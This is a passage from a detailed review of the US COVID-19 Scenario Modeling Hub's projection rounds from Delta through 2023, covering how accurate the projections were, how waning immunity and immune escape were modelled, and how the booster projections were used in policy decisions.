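| Deaths | 4,700 | 6,000 | 14,000 |

The projections were too low almost from the start. From July 4 to July 31, states reported 1,256,000 cases, while the median projection was 516,000. In each of the first nine weeks, reported cases were above the 95% intervals of all four scenarios.

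Truelove and colleagues also report that the 95% intervals captured the size of the peak. In the most pessimistic scenario, the interval for peak weekly cases ran from 140,000 to 1,525,000, which includes the observed 1,150,000. But that interval is for the projected peak in the second half of September. Cases actually peaked around the start of September, when the intervals were still too low.

This helps explain why two accounts of the same round disagree about timing. Truelove and colleagues call it "relatively accurate," while Howerton and colleagues say the ensemble missed both timing and size. Projecting a peak two or three weeks late is a fairly small error for a six-month projection, but a large one for a hospital deciding when to bring in extra staff.

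The timing may have looked worse to the public. WUSF's *Delta Variant Will Drive Steep Rise In U.S. COVID Deaths* (2021), an NPR story about the hub's release on July 21, gave a peak in mid-October, which would make the projection about six weeks late. Truelove and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### How useful the warning was

Round 7 still correctly projected the most important outcome, a resurgence, in all four scenarios. Reported cases had reached a low point in June and almost every state had lifted its mask mandate, so a projection that continued recent levels would have shown no wave.

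The ensemble was also good at identifying the states most at risk. In the first four weeks, the rank correlation between projected and reported cases per person was 0.87, and seven of the ten states with the highest projected rates were among the ten with the highest reported rates. Part of this ranking may have been easy to predict, because states where Delta was already spreading in early July were likely to keep some of the highest case rates for a few weeks. Truelove and colleagues do not compare the result with a simple ranking of states by their latest case rates.

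Low-risk states were harder to identify. The ensemble projected no major resurgence in North or South Dakota, where vaccination was low but many people had already been infected. Cases then rose substantially in every state, including the Dakotas.

Truelove and colleagues say that the projections were public in early July, two months before the peak. According to NPR, however, they were released on July 21, which would have given the public about six weeks' warning. Cases were already climbing by July 21, and Justin Lessler, an epidemiologist with the hub, told NPR that events were "matching our most pessimistic scenarios."

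Some news reports also presented the projections as a forecast. The Becker's Hospital Review article *COVID-19 surge will peak in mid-October, new model predicts* described the scenario with 70% vaccination coverage and a more transmissible Delta variant as the most likely one. The hub had not assigned probabilities to its scenarios, and Truelove and colleagues call this one the most pessimistic. Readers who took it as the expected outcome would have prepared for about a third of the cases that occurred at the peak.

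Loo and colleagues say that Rounds 6 and 7 helped with planning for Delta despite their poor scores. But the two national decisions they trace directly to the hub's work, on vaccinating children and on boosters, drew on later rounds. The evidence that the Delta warning changed what anyone did is therefore weaker than the evidence that it predicted the right direction.

### Why the scenario axes do not explain the miss

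The transmissibility assumptions in both Delta rounds bracketed most published estimates for the variant, and Truelove and colleagues consider 60% close to most of them, so an underestimate of how easily Delta spread is probably not the explanation.

Vaccine coverage does not explain why the projections were too low either. In Round 6, actual coverage fell between the two assumed levels. In Round 7, it ended above both, so correcting the assumptions would have pushed the projections further below the actual wave, although vaccinations given after the peak could not have affected the peak.

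The main causes must therefore be factors that the hub had not varied between scenarios, or problems in the models themselves. Howerton and colleagues suggest faster waning of vaccine protection, a shorter serial interval, different severity and changed behavior. Some need only a new parameter value, while others may need a new state or flow in the model.

### Waning immunity

Eight of the nine teams assumed that immunity from vaccination and infection would not wane. Truelove and colleagues call this assumption incorrect and say it left the models with far too few people susceptible to Delta. Correcting it requires adding a flow from immune back to susceptible, or just changing the flow's rate if the model already has one.

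A modest loss of immunity can make a wave much larger. Suppose 65% of people are immune and each Delta case infects an average of 1.28 others. In the simplest model, with no further vaccination or change in behavior, about 14% of the population catches Delta before the wave ends. Now suppose that 10% of the population loses its immunity just after the teams have fitted their models. The susceptible share rises from 35% to 45%, and each case infects about 1.65 others. About 30% of the population then catches Delta, and the peak is more than four times as high.

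If those people instead lose their protection before the fitting, the spring data would already reflect the extra susceptible people, and a model without waning could match those data by using a higher β. It would then get Delta's early growth right, and the real wave would be only about 29% larger than projected. Earlier waning is therefore a poor explanation for the July error. Immunity that protected less well against Delta than against Alpha could explain it better, because Alpha was dominant in the spring and the data from then would not have shown the difference.

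That would also require a way for Delta to infect immune people. Many vaccine models already let vaccinated people catch the disease at a reduced rate, which a modeler could raise. A model that treats everyone who has recovered as fully immune would need a new flow that allows reinfection.

It is unclear whether these omissions came from the scenarios or the models. The hub told teams that Delta did not evade immunity. It gave contradictory instructions on waning immunity, telling teams in one place not to model it and leaving the choice to them in another. Virginia's modelers had already included limited waning of natural immunity in May.

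The one team that did include waning may have had little influence on the combined result, because Round 7 used the trimmed pool.

### A shorter serial interval

The serial interval is the time between one person's first symptoms and those of someone they infect. Modelers often use it to estimate the generation time, which is the time from one infection to the next. If each case infects R others and the generation time is g days, weekly growth is roughly:

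```
weekly growth = R^(7/g)

R = 1.5, g = 5 days:   1.5^1.40 = 1.76
R = 1.5, g = 4 days:   1.5^1.75 = 2.03
```

After four weeks at these rates, cases would be 9.7 times their starting level with a five-day generation time and 17 times with a four-day one. A shorter generation time could therefore explain part of the shortfall in July.

Shorter stages of infection explain only a small part of the wave's size. If every stage takes four-fifths as long, then, leaving aside vaccination and the seasons, the epidemic peaks sooner and 25% higher but infects the same number of people. Reported cases peaked at about three times the projected level.

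In a model with separate groups for people infected with Delta, this change requires only new values for the rates at which they become infectious and recover, with β adjusted to keep R the same. A model that combines all infections would have to split them by variant or change the rates gradually as Delta took over.

The effect of a shorter generation time depends on what the modeler holds fixed. In Round 7, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub fixed Delta's transmissibility, so a shorter generation time would have produced faster growth. If a team estimates transmissibility from observed growth, a shorter generation time lowers the estimate. Growth by a factor of 2.03 per week implies an R of 1.66 with a five-day generation time but 1.5 with a four-day one. In January 2022, the hub noted that a shorter serial interval for Omicron would mean a smaller advantage over Delta and a smaller wave.

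### Severity

If Delta was more or less severe than earlier variants, most models would need only new values for the share of infections that lead to hospital admission or death. A model would need extra population groups only if severity depended on something it did not track, such as past vaccination.

The assumptions about severity may also have been wrong, although they cannot explain why the ensemble projected too few cases. In the scenario with 70% coverage, the projected peaks imply about 13.5 admissions per 100 reported cases and 11 deaths per 100 admissions, while the reported peaks imply 7.6 and 16. If the ensemble had only projected too few infections, cases, admissions and deaths would all have been too low by the same factor.

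More testing or many mild infections among vaccinated people would reduce admissions per case. More severe illness among hospital patients would increase deaths per admission. These ratios are only a rough guide because they compare separate medians, and cases, admissions and deaths may peak in different weeks.

### Behavior

The scenarios in Rounds 6 and 7 no longer differed in their restrictions. In Round 7, each team chose its own assumptions about restrictions and caution and applied the same ones to all four scenarios. The hub reminded teams that most schools planned to reopen in person and asked them not to include new restrictions in response to rising cases.

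Howerton and colleagues suggest that people changed their behavior because cases were low in early summer. Raising the transmission rate, β, would correct the error if people had simply mixed more in July than a team expected, but a fixed schedule for β cannot represent behavior that responds to the size of the epidemic. The model needs a new link from recent cases or deaths back to β. Changed behavior may also have contributed to a second rise in Delta cases in mid-autumn, which none of the scenarios captured.

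### Separating the causes

Neither Truelove and colleagues nor Howerton and colleagues tested these causes experimentally. To do so, each team would have to rerun its model using only data up to July 3, with every combination of the four changes, from none to all four, which makes 16 versions. Comparing the team that included waning with the eight that did not is a poor substitute, because their models also differed in many other ways.

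Every rerun would also require refitting each model. A shorter generation time, weaker immunity against Delta and more mixing can all produce the same growth in July, so a good fit to July's cases would not show which was responsible. Their effects differ later, as the number of susceptible people falls.

The hub investigated waning immunity first, in Round 8, a training round with data up to August 14. The round varied how quickly immunity faded and how much protection remained afterwards. The hub did not release the results publicly.

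## Rounds 9 to 12: the arrival of Omicron

The hub ran four rounds between September 2021 and January 2022. Round 9 included a hypothetical variant that would start spreading in mid-November, and Omicron emerged in South Africa at almost exactly that time. The hub had assumed its variant would be more transmissible than Delta, but Omicron spread largely by infecting people who already had immunity. Omicron made Round 10 obsolete before the hub released it. Rounds 11 and 12 focused on Omicron and produced some of the hub's best projections.

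### The benefit of vaccinating children

In Round 9, nine teams projected what vaccinating children aged 5 to 11 would achieve over the 26 weeks from September 12, 2021, with and without a variant 50% more transmissible than Delta. They assumed uptake in each state would follow the pattern already seen among 12- to 17-year-olds. They also assumed the vaccine would work as well in young children as in older people, and as well against the new variant as against Delta.

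To estimate the benefit, the hub's researchers first compared the scenarios within each model. They then pooled the nine differences, much as they would pool the results of nine clinical trials. *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children* reports these reductions for people of all ages between November 1 and March 12:

| | No new variant | Variant 50% more transmissible |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7.2% (about 430,000) | 10.1% (about 860,000) |
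| Hospital admissions | 8.7% (about 47,000) | 11.8% (about 93,000) |
| Deaths | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The estimates for deaths were the least certain. Without a new variant, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction to a 2% increase. These intervals mostly show how closely the models agreed, since there were not yet any estimates from outside trials of how well the vaccine worked in this age group.

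Children aged 5 to 11 make up only 7.6% of the US population, and very few of them die of COVID-19. Most of the projected reduction in deaths must therefore come from children infecting fewer adults. That benefit depends on the vaccine preventing infection, which is harder than preventing severe illness.

The state estimates were much noisier. In the scenarios without a new variant, the estimated effect of vaccination ranged from 22% fewer cases to 7.5% more. Vaccination is unlikely to have increased cases in any state, so the estimated increases probably reflect random variation between simulations.

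The hub published the projections on September 22, almost six weeks before the vaccine committee recommended vaccinating the age group. The scenarios with vaccination assumed that more than half of these children would receive two doses by March 12, but only 26.3% did. Because the lower level of this axis was no vaccination at all, almost any shortfall would have fallen within its range, and the evaluation by Howerton and colleagues still counts the axis as having bracketed reality.

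### How Round 9's projections held up

In the scenario with vaccination and no new variant, the correlation across states between projected and reported cumulative cases per person was 0.83 up to October 30. By December 11, 13 weeks into the round, it had fallen to 0.67. The share of the variation between states that the projections accounted for, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 69% to 45%. The December figure includes the early weeks, when the correlation was higher, so the correlation for the later weeks alone was probably below 0.67.

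Omicron does not explain this decline, because it did not pass half of US infections until December 25, and the researchers ended their comparison on December 11 to avoid it. The ensemble's median projected that cases would fall through December, but cases and hospital admissions began to rise in November, while Delta was still dominant. Most states had more cases and deaths than projected. Teams had chosen their own assumptions about waning immunity, the seasons and behavior, and the researchers could not identify which assumptions caused the differences between models. The hub had left out booster doses, but that should have made the projections too high rather than too low.

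Howerton and colleagues found that Round 9 still scored better than the two Delta rounds on the usual measures of accuracy and trends. They connect this improvement with better information about Delta.

The scenarios with a new variant had the timing nearly right, assuming that it would make up 1% of circulating viruses on November 15. But the models projected a slow, moderate rise in cases and deaths into early 2022, nothing like the sudden wave that Omicron caused.

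### Transmissibility and immune escape

A variant can outcompete Delta by spreading more easily between susceptible people or by infecting people who are immune to Delta. Let S be the share of people susceptible to Delta, and let e be the share of immune people whom the new variant can infect. The effective reproduction number is the number of people one case infects at the current level of immunity:

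```
R_eff = R0 × [ S + e × (1 − S) ]
```

Suppose 80% of people are immune to Delta and Delta's R0 is 5. Its effective reproduction number is then 5 × 0.2 = 1, so cases stay level. One new variant is three times as transmissible but has no immune escape. Another is no more transmissible than Delta but can infect half of the immune people. Both have an effective reproduction number of 3:

| | Three times as transmissible | 50% immune escape |
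|---|---|---|
| R0 | 15 | 5 |
| Share of people susceptible | 20% | 60% |
| Effective reproduction number | 3 | 3 |
| Share of infections in people immune to Delta | 0% | 67% |
| Population infected by the end of the wave | 19% | 56% |
| The same, after vaccinating another 5% of the population | 13% | 54% |

The last two rows assume that behavior stays the same and nobody loses immunity during the wave. These variants could not be told apart from early case counts alone, yet the escape variant eventually infects three times as many people. Vaccinating another 5% of the population, all previously susceptible, prevents about a third of infections with the more transmissible variant but only about 5% of those with the escape variant.

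In this example, Round 9's variant would have an effective reproduction number of just 1.5. A variant with Delta's transmissibility could match that if it were able to infect one in eight immune people. Immune escape has such a large effect only when most people are immune. If 30% of people were immune, even a variant that could infect all of them would have an effective reproduction number only 43% higher than its predecessor's. That is less than the advantage the hub had assumed for Alpha, so focusing on transmissibility made more sense early in the pandemic than by the autumn of 2021.

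Omicron probably had both advantages. *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children* calls its immune escape substantial and says higher transmissibility may also have contributed. The paper describes Round 9's variant as a hypothetical "stress test" and suggests that vaccinating children would still have brought some benefit. But the study's larger estimates for a new variant depended on the vaccine working as well as before. The teams had assumed effectiveness of 60% to 95% against Delta. A later estimate from the Omicron period put effectiveness against symptomatic infection in this age group at about 60%, with marked waning after two months.

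Other modelers faced the same problem once Omicron appeared. *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England*, by Barnard, Davies and colleagues, assumed several levels of immune escape and set transmissibility at each level to match Omicron's observed growth. The growth data alone did not show which combination was right.

Bouchnita, Fox and colleagues (2021) at the University of Texas compared two Omicron scenarios in *COVID-19 Scenario Projections*. In the first, Omicron was 50% more transmissible than Delta and had 10% immune escape. In the second, it was as transmissible as Delta and had 85% immune escape. Omicron quickly overtook Delta in both. In their projections, with the same booster uptake, reported cases peaked at about 246,000 a day in the first scenario and 548,000 in the second. They had not matched the scenarios for early growth, so some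 of the gap reflects different speeds of spread.

Immune escape also changes how severe a variant appears, because people with past immunity may catch Omicron but still have some protection against serious illness. *Omicron scenarios* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguished baseline severity, which applies to people with no protection, from the lower severity seen across all infections. In the example above, the escape variant causes three times as many infections as the more transmissible one. If past immunity reduces an infected person's risk of hospital admission by 80%, the escape variant causes only 1.4 times as many admissions. A hospital would overestimate demand if it looked only at infections, and underestimate it if it looked only at the lower risk per infection.

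### Round 10 and the cost of delay

The *COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub Round 10 Announcement* (2021), published by MIDAS, a network of infectious disease modelers, asked teams to project 12 months ahead instead of six. According to Runge and colleagues, the round was meant to estimate how many people would need boosters to offset waning immunity, and its data ended on November 13. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant on November 24.

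The teams had made their projections, but the hub canceled the release. The number of boosters needed depends on how well boosters and past infections protect people, and Omicron had changed both. The comparison between high and low booster coverage was out of date along with the projections, so a warning that the results excluded the new variant would not have been enough.

Omicron accounted for a majority of US infections 31 days after South Africa announced the variant. If the hub had finished designing a round on the day of the announcement, its average lag of five weeks would have meant a release on December 29, four days after Omicron became dominant. With its shortest lag, two weeks, the release would have come on December 8, and with its longest, ten weeks, on February 2.

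Even a quick round could be partly out of date by the time it was released. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub released Round 11 on January 4, using data through December 18. By then, the hub considered only the two low-severity scenarios plausible, so half of the projections were already of little use for planning. Round 12 came out on January 26. In two of its scenarios, national hospital admissions peaked in the weeks of January 15 and January 22, so the round came too late to warn hospitals of the peak but could still help them plan for the decline.

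The hub partly got around the delay by publishing a warning on December 22, before Round 11 was complete, and leaving the details for the full round. Every planning projection produced by then showed a large wave, and the hub warned that cases would probably exceed the Delta peak by the first week of January. Projections of hospital admissions were much less certain. Depending on Omicron's severity, weekly admissions could reach anywhere from half the Delta peak to twice the pandemic's previous high.

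### The Omicron projections

Round 11's scenarios varied severity on one axis and a combination of immune escape and transmissibility on the other. *Omicron surge may peak in January, models predict* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reported that eight models contributed. Most projected that cases and hospitalizations would peak by the end of January, and all projected a peak before the end of February.

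In the low-severity scenarios, the median projection was 832,000 hospital admissions by March 12 with high immune escape and lower transmissibility, and 1,547,000 with low immune escape and higher transmissibility. Because both properties differed between the scenarios, the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the difference in admissions.

These medians come from the hub's archived note. Becker's reported 750,000 and 822,000 at the time of release, so the hub seems to have revised its figures later. The note gives no reason for the change, which nearly doubled the second estimate.

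Round 12 dropped the pairing. According to *Epihiper*, a paper about a simulation model used in the round, the scenarios set immune escape at 50% or 80% and the risk of severe outcomes at 30% or 70% of Delta's. The hub's note reported that assumptions about immune escape had little effect on any of the projections, possibly because both levels were high. In the earlier example, increasing escape from 50% to 80% raises the susceptible share from 60% to 84%, a much smaller change than going from no escape to 50%. The teams had also seen Omicron spread in the United States by then, so they could fit their models to its actual growth.

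### How teams changed their models

Several teams had to change parameter values and also let immunity depend on its source. The University of Virginia team had previously represented new variants mainly by changing their transmissibility. For Round 11, it introduced a model that grouped people by vaccine doses and by the variant that had infected them, so each group could have its own susceptibility to Omicron. *Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity* (Porebski, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2024) describes the change. The team specified Omicron's immune escape and let the fitted transmission rate capture any increase in transmissibility, unless the scenario prescribed one. It also shortened the assumed incubation and infectious periods by 30%.

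The Texas model tracked immunity from Delta infection, Omicron infection and vaccination separately. Outside the hub, IHME, a health research institute at the University of Washington, announced a "fundamentally new model structure" on December 22 in *COVID-19 model update* (2021). IHME explained that its old model could not represent waning immunity or different levels of protection between individual variants.

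At least one team did not finish rebuilding its model in time for the hub's December work. Pillai, Toh and colleagues (2024) report in *Agent-based modeling of the COVID-19 pandemic in Florida* that they reconsidered how their model handled Omicron after that work. They then added waning immunity, which the model had lacked, and explored several explanations for the variant's rapid spread.

### Why Rounds 11 and 12 did well

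On all four scenario axes in these two rounds, the assumed values fell on either side of later estimates of Omicron's properties. The projections followed the wave closely, and these were the only full-length rounds in which the ensemble beat the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts for cases and hospital admissions.

The forecasts were an unusually weak comparison in these weeks. The forecast for Christmas week dated from late November, when Omicron had only just become known, while the Round 11 teams had data up to December 18. The Round 12 teams had data up to January 8, at least as recent as the data used for the forecasts for the rest of January. The scenario teams had this advantage for about a third of each 12-week projection period, including much of the peak, when case numbers, and therefore potential errors, were largest. This probably explains some of the ensemble's lead, but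 it does not explain how well the projections followed the decline in February and March, when forecasters had newer data.

Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results but say that the cause is "not completely clear." One is that the scenarios drew on early data from South Africa, which showed the variant spreading fast despite widespread immunity. Round 9's designers could not have known this. The data were less informative about severity, so Round 11 covered a wide range of severities, which made bracketing easier. Good early information about a variant is not enough by itself, though. The hub also knew roughly how transmissible Delta was in Rounds 6 and 7, and those projections were among its worst.

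Another suggestion is that high immune escape made populations more alike in their susceptibility. If 60% of people in one state and 80% in another are immune to Delta, the first state has twice the share of susceptible people, so a team that misjudges immunity by that much will badly misjudge a Delta wave. If Omicron can infect 80% of those immune people, 88% of the first state and 84% of the second are susceptible to it, so even a large error about past infections or vaccine protection makes little difference. This is the most convincing of the proposed reasons, because misjudged immunity was a likely cause of the Delta miss and the same mistake would have affected Omicron projections much less.

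Howerton and colleagues also point to relatively stable behavior, but they had no direct measure of how much people's precautions reduced transmission. In its December warning, the hub had urged people to avoid gatherings, wear masks and get boosters to prevent the worst projections from coming true. A strong public response could have made the projections too high even if the models were sound.

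The short projection period probably helped too. Over 12 weeks, fewer people lose immunity and another variant has less time to take over than in a six-month round. The improved models may also have contributed, but no one can separate their effect from that of the other factors without running the older versions on the same scenarios and data. Rounds 11 and 12 also provide less evidence of good performance than two independent rounds would, because Round 12 was an update of Round 11 and both projected the same wave.

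## Rounds 13 to 16: waning immunity and immune escape

In July 2021, eight of the nine teams in Round 7 assumed that immunity would not wane. Eight months later, waning was one of the two scenario axes in Round 13, so every model had to represent it. The hub assumed roughly the right duration of immunity, but the models' projections differed widely and scored badly. Projections from Rounds 14 to 16 scored better, and those from Rounds 14 and 15 informed the US decision on boosters in September 2022.

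### What Round 13 projected

Round 13 used data up to mid-March 2022, just after the first Omicron wave, and covered the next 52 weeks. Protection against infection lasted a median of 10 months in two scenarios and 4 months in the other two. In each pair, one scenario had no new variant, and the other had a variant with moderate immune escape that began spreading on May 1.

Later estimates of waning fell between the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's two assumptions, but Howerton and colleagues found that the projections did poorly on every measure and got worse quickly as the round went on. The hub projected 95,800 deaths over the year in the most optimistic scenario (95% interval 9,000 to 324,000) and 211,000 in the most pessimistic (95% interval 52,000 to 466,000).

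The hub also estimated when the United States would pass one million reported deaths. Although the country was only about 35,000 deaths short at the time, the middle half of the ensemble's distribution ran from May 5 to November 14, assuming no new variant.

In *Round 13*, a presentation to the US Food and Drug Administration's vaccine advisers, Lessler (2022) explained that the models' projections did not follow a common trajectory that the ensemble could capture. Changing how immunity waned over time could meaningfully change a projection, even when the median duration of immunity stayed the same. Howerton and colleagues later reported the same sensitivity in some models when the average duration and the minimum level of protection were both fixed.

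### Why the shape of waning matters

If people move from the recovered group back to the susceptible group in a single step at a constant rate ω, everyone who is still immune has the same chance of losing protection each day, whether they recovered last week or last year. Even if immunity lasts six months on average, many people in the model lose it much sooner.

A modeler can instead make people pass through several immune stages before they become susceptible. With k stages, people have to leave each one k times as fast to keep the same average duration:

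```
dR1/dt = γ I − kω R1
dR2/dt = kω R1 − kω R2
  ...
dS/dt  = −β S I / N + kω Rk
```

The share of people who have lost protection by time t after recovery is then:

```
share lost = 1 − e^(−x) × [1 + x + x²/2! + ... + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

where x = kωt
```

With a mean duration of six months, the results are:

| Time since recovery | One step | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 26% | 14% |
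| 6 months | 63% | 59% | 57% |
| 9 months | 78% | 80% | 85% |

The three versions have nearly the same number of newly susceptible people at six months, but at three months the single-step model has almost three times as many as the four-stage model.

This difference can shift the next wave by months. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and a large wave has just left 80% of people newly immune and 20% susceptible. Infections can grow again once 40% of people are susceptible, so a quarter of the immune group must first lose protection. If few people catch the disease in the meantime, that takes 1.7 months in the single-step model, 2.9 with two stages and 3.8 with four. More people also become susceptible during the later wave. In the three months after infections can start growing, another 30% of the original immune group would lose protection in the single-step model, compared with 41% in the four-stage model.

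No value of ω makes the single-step model match the four-stage model, so the number of stages is part of the model's structure. To match the four-stage model at three months, the single-step model would need a mean duration of protection of more than 19 months. Only 37% of people would then have lost protection by nine months, compared with 85% in the four-stage model.

The hub fixed the median duration of protection rather than the mean, but this only slightly reduces the differences between versions. With a median of four months, half of the immune group has lost protection by four months in every version. At two months, the share that has lost protection is 29% with one stage, 21% with two and 11% with four.

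The timing of Round 13 made the problem worse because Omicron had infected a large share of the population within a few weeks, so many people were at the same point on the waning curve. If infections are spread evenly over time, the immune share of the population depends only on the infection rate and the average duration of immunity. For example, if 1% of people are infected each week and immunity lasts 26 weeks on average, about 26% are immune whatever the number of stages.

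In Round 16, the hub still let teams choose the shape of the waning curve, constraining only one point on it. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *Round 15* (2022), which kept its old heading after being updated with the Round 16 instructions, specifies a median waning time of three to eight months and a 40% to 60% reduction in protection. Teams could use a slower decline to a lower level, provided that half of their population had reached the specified reduction within three to eight months.

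Giving teams more freedom to choose the shape of the waning curve has some value, because nobody knew the right one. The same instructions cited a study suggesting that vaccine protection was still declining after nine months. But the scenario labels did not show users that two models with "four-month immunity" could imply very different numbers of susceptible people that summer.

### Other sources of disagreement in Round 13

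Howerton and colleagues also suggest that low incidence at the time of fitting contributed to the poor performance. Suppose one team estimates an R0 of 5 with 15% of people susceptible, and another estimates an R0 of 3 with 25% susceptible. In both models, each case infects 0.75 others on average, so both fit a falling epidemic equally well. If another 10% of the population then loses immunity, each case infects 1.25 others in the first model but only 1.05 in the second.

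A large wave would help distinguish these models, because the same number of infections would slow the epidemic more in the first model. When there are few infections, the data do little to distinguish them, and random variation and reporting changes affect the fit more. The hub warned at the time that states were revising their death counts and that testing was likely to change.

According to Lessler, only four of the six national models included the BA.2 subvariant, and some of those four also included changes in behavior. Three of the four projected a small resurgence in April and May. By mid-June, weekly hospital admissions had reached 32,000, in line with the more pessimistic scenarios.

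Howerton and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed to the error. Sensitivity to waning is the best-supported cause, because it appeared within individual models when the average duration and minimum protection did not change. But separating it from the other causes would require every team to rerun Round 13 with the same waning curve.

### Rounds 14 and 15 and the booster decision

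The next two rounds examined options for offering bivalent boosters, which target both the original virus and Omicron. Round 14 compared a campaign for people aged 50 and over with one for all adults. Round 15 assumed a campaign for all adults and compared a September start with a November one. Both rounds modeled each option with and without a hypothetical "variant X," which had 40% immune escape and was 20% more severe.

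These are the hub's estimates of the benefit if no new variant appeared:

| | Round 14: all adults instead of ages 50 and over | Round 15: September instead of November |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | June 4, 2022 | July 30, 2022 |
| Released | July 19 | August 12 |
| Hospital admissions prevented | 348,000 (−64,000 to 759,000) | 137,000 (21,000 to 251,000) |
| Deaths prevented | 43,000 (−23,000 to 108,000) | 9,700 (500 to 19,000) |

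Both Round 14 intervals include zero. Sara Oliver of CDC presented the results to the vaccine committee on September 1. In *Evidence to Recommendations Framework* (2022), she reported that vaccinating all adults would reduce admissions by more than 20% and deaths by more than 15%, but gave no interval for either. The hub's July note had put the reductions at more than 15% and 10%. Neither document explains the difference, although the higher figures are consistent with the hub's totals.

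The committee voted 13 to 1 for each of the two bivalent boosters, Pfizer's for people aged 12 and over and Moderna's for adults. *Interim Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (Rosenblum, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) cites the hub's projections among the evidence. The committee also saw that three doses of the old vaccine were only 34% effective against hospitalization after five months, and that an earlier bivalent version had produced more antibodies against Omicron than the old booster.

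The vaccine committee, ACIP, was about to recommend a booster targeting BA.4 and BA.5 that had not yet produced any human data. According to the committee's minutes (ACIP, 2022), one member objected that there was little evidence on which to make a confident decision. *Mortality Projections Spur CDC Booster Approval* reports that Matthew Daley, who led the committee's COVID-19 working group, argued that waiting for clinical data would delay the campaign until November or December. He then cited Round 15's projection that waiting could lead to 9,700 deaths and 137,000 hospitalizations.

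This is probably the clearest example of the hub's work affecting a national decision, but the argument is partly circular. The projections assumed that the new boosters would be 80% effective against symptomatic disease from strains without further immune escape, although the hub had listed their unknown efficacy as a limitation. The estimated harm from waiting for data therefore depended on an assumption that the data might have changed. Acting quickly could still be right, because a less effective booster might also save many lives, but the 9,700 figure could not establish how effective the booster was.

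The estimate also depended on uptake. Both Round 15 scenarios assumed adult coverage close to that of influenza vaccines, at about 34% for ages 18 to 49, 50% for ages 50 to 64 and 68% for older people. Actual coverage was between the September and November curves in only 9 of the 24 weeks that Howerton and colleagues checked, probably because uptake started on time but then fell behind even the November curve. If so, starting in September probably helped less than projected. In Round 14, by contrast, coverage stayed between the curves for the narrower campaign and the influenza-like one in all 23 weeks checked.

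### From single variants to categories

By October 2022, many Omicron descendants were spreading at once, and nobody knew which would dominate. Round 16 grouped them into levels by the number of important mutations in the part of the spike protein that attaches to human cells. BQ.1 was in level 5, its close relative BQ.1.1 in level 6, and XBB in level 7. In two scenarios, level 5 variants had 25% immune escape relative to BA.5.2, a version of BA.5, while in the other two, variants in levels 6 and 7 had 50%. The scenarios also differed in booster uptake.

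Teams could model each category as a single variant, so they did not have to guess which member would become dominant and needed to add only one new strain to a model instead of a dozen. In December 2022, the Virginia Department of Health (2022) similarly used a single "Adaptive-Variant X" in its own projections to represent a group of immune-escaping variants.

This approach made the account of competition between variants less realistic. In the 25% scenarios, teams had to treat level 6 and 7 variants as if they had no more immune escape than the older strains. But variants from several levels could spread together, so neither immune escape assumption described the whole mixture. In Round 17, the hub moved further from individual variants and assumed a constant amount of immune escape per year.

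Grouping variants also did not remove the dependence on waning. In Round 16, immune escape reduced whatever protection a person had. Suppose recent immunity gives 80% protection against infection with the current strain, and waning halves this to 40%. The risk of infection, compared with someone who has no immunity, is then:

| | Recent immunity | Waned immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Current strain | 20% | 60% |
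| Variant with 25% escape | 40% | 70% |
| Variant with 50% escape | 60% | 80% |

The variant with 50% immune escape triples the risk for people with recent immunity but raises it by only a third for those whose immunity has waned. Because Round 16 gave the new variants the same transmissibility as the old ones, their advantage came entirely from this added risk. A model with fast waning would therefore project a slower takeover than one with slow waning, even if both used the same value for immune escape.

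### How well the later rounds did

Howerton and colleagues found that Rounds 14 to 16 performed well on the usual measures of accuracy. The ensemble correctly projected further waves and their approximate size, but was less accurate about their timing.

In July 2022, the hub said that, without a new variant, COVID-19 levels might continue to rise nationally and remain high through early autumn. But reported cases, which had leveled off in June and July, fell in August, according to the committee's minutes. The share of positive tests also fell that month, so reduced testing was probably not the only reason for the decline in cases.

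A projection can score well despite this kind of error, because an ensemble of models that disagree about timing may have a wide interval in every week. Such an interval helps a hospital decide how many beds it might need, but is less useful for deciding when to cancel planned surgery.

### Scenarios that nothing could rule out

Howerton and colleagues counted Rounds 13 to 16 as valid until the study's data ended in March 2023, because each round had a scenario axis for immune-escape variants and they had no estimates that could rule out the assumptions on that axis.

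A stricter rule would have counted BA.5, which made up 88.7% of sequenced US viruses by the last week of August 2022, as a new variant. That would have ended the scoring of Round 13's two no-variant scenarios within 24 weeks, removing at least 27 of the 51 weeks scored for each. The two scenarios with a variant arriving in May could still have been scored, since Lessler considered their hypothetical variant not entirely unlike BA.4 and BA.5.

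The rule makes the later scenarios look more durable than the evidence supports. The first ten public rounds had about 15 scored weeks each, and the last four had about 35. Some of this increase came from longer projection periods, but the later rounds also could not end early. The extra scored weeks are therefore not good evidence that the hub had become better at anticipating variants.

The broad scenarios do not explain why Rounds 14 to 16 had better accuracy scores than Round 13. Cutting a round off when a new variant takes over tends to help its score, but these three rounds were not cut off. Round 13 was also counted as valid throughout, and it still scored badly.

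There are other reasons for caution about the improvement. Rounds 14 to 16 had 90 scored weeks in total but covered only about 40 calendar weeks, and all three included the same 18 weeks of autumn and winter. Waves had also become much smaller than the first Omicron wave. Smaller waves cannot fully explain the improvement, because Round 13 covered the same winter and did poorly, although the later rounds started 12 to 33 weeks after it and had newer data. In Round 16, both vaccination scenarios assumed more boosters than people received, so errors in the scenarios and the models may have partly canceled each other out.

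Round 16's categories could have allowed a firmer test, because researchers can tell from sequencing data whether level 5 variants or those in levels 6 and 7 became dominant, even without an estimate of immune escape. The hub could have set a threshold before the round for dropping each pair of scenarios, then scored only the remaining pair.

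## Rounds 17 to 19: annual vaccination and irregular waves

By 2023, most Americans had some immunity to COVID-19, and the main policy question was whether to offer an updated vaccine every year, and to whom. Rounds 17 to 19 compared possible vaccine recommendations. In Rounds 17 and 18, the hub no longer specified the next variant and instead assumed that the virus would escape immunity at a steady yearly rate. In 2024–25, the ensemble projected that the main wave would come in the winter, but it came in the summer.

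### Round 17's two-year projections

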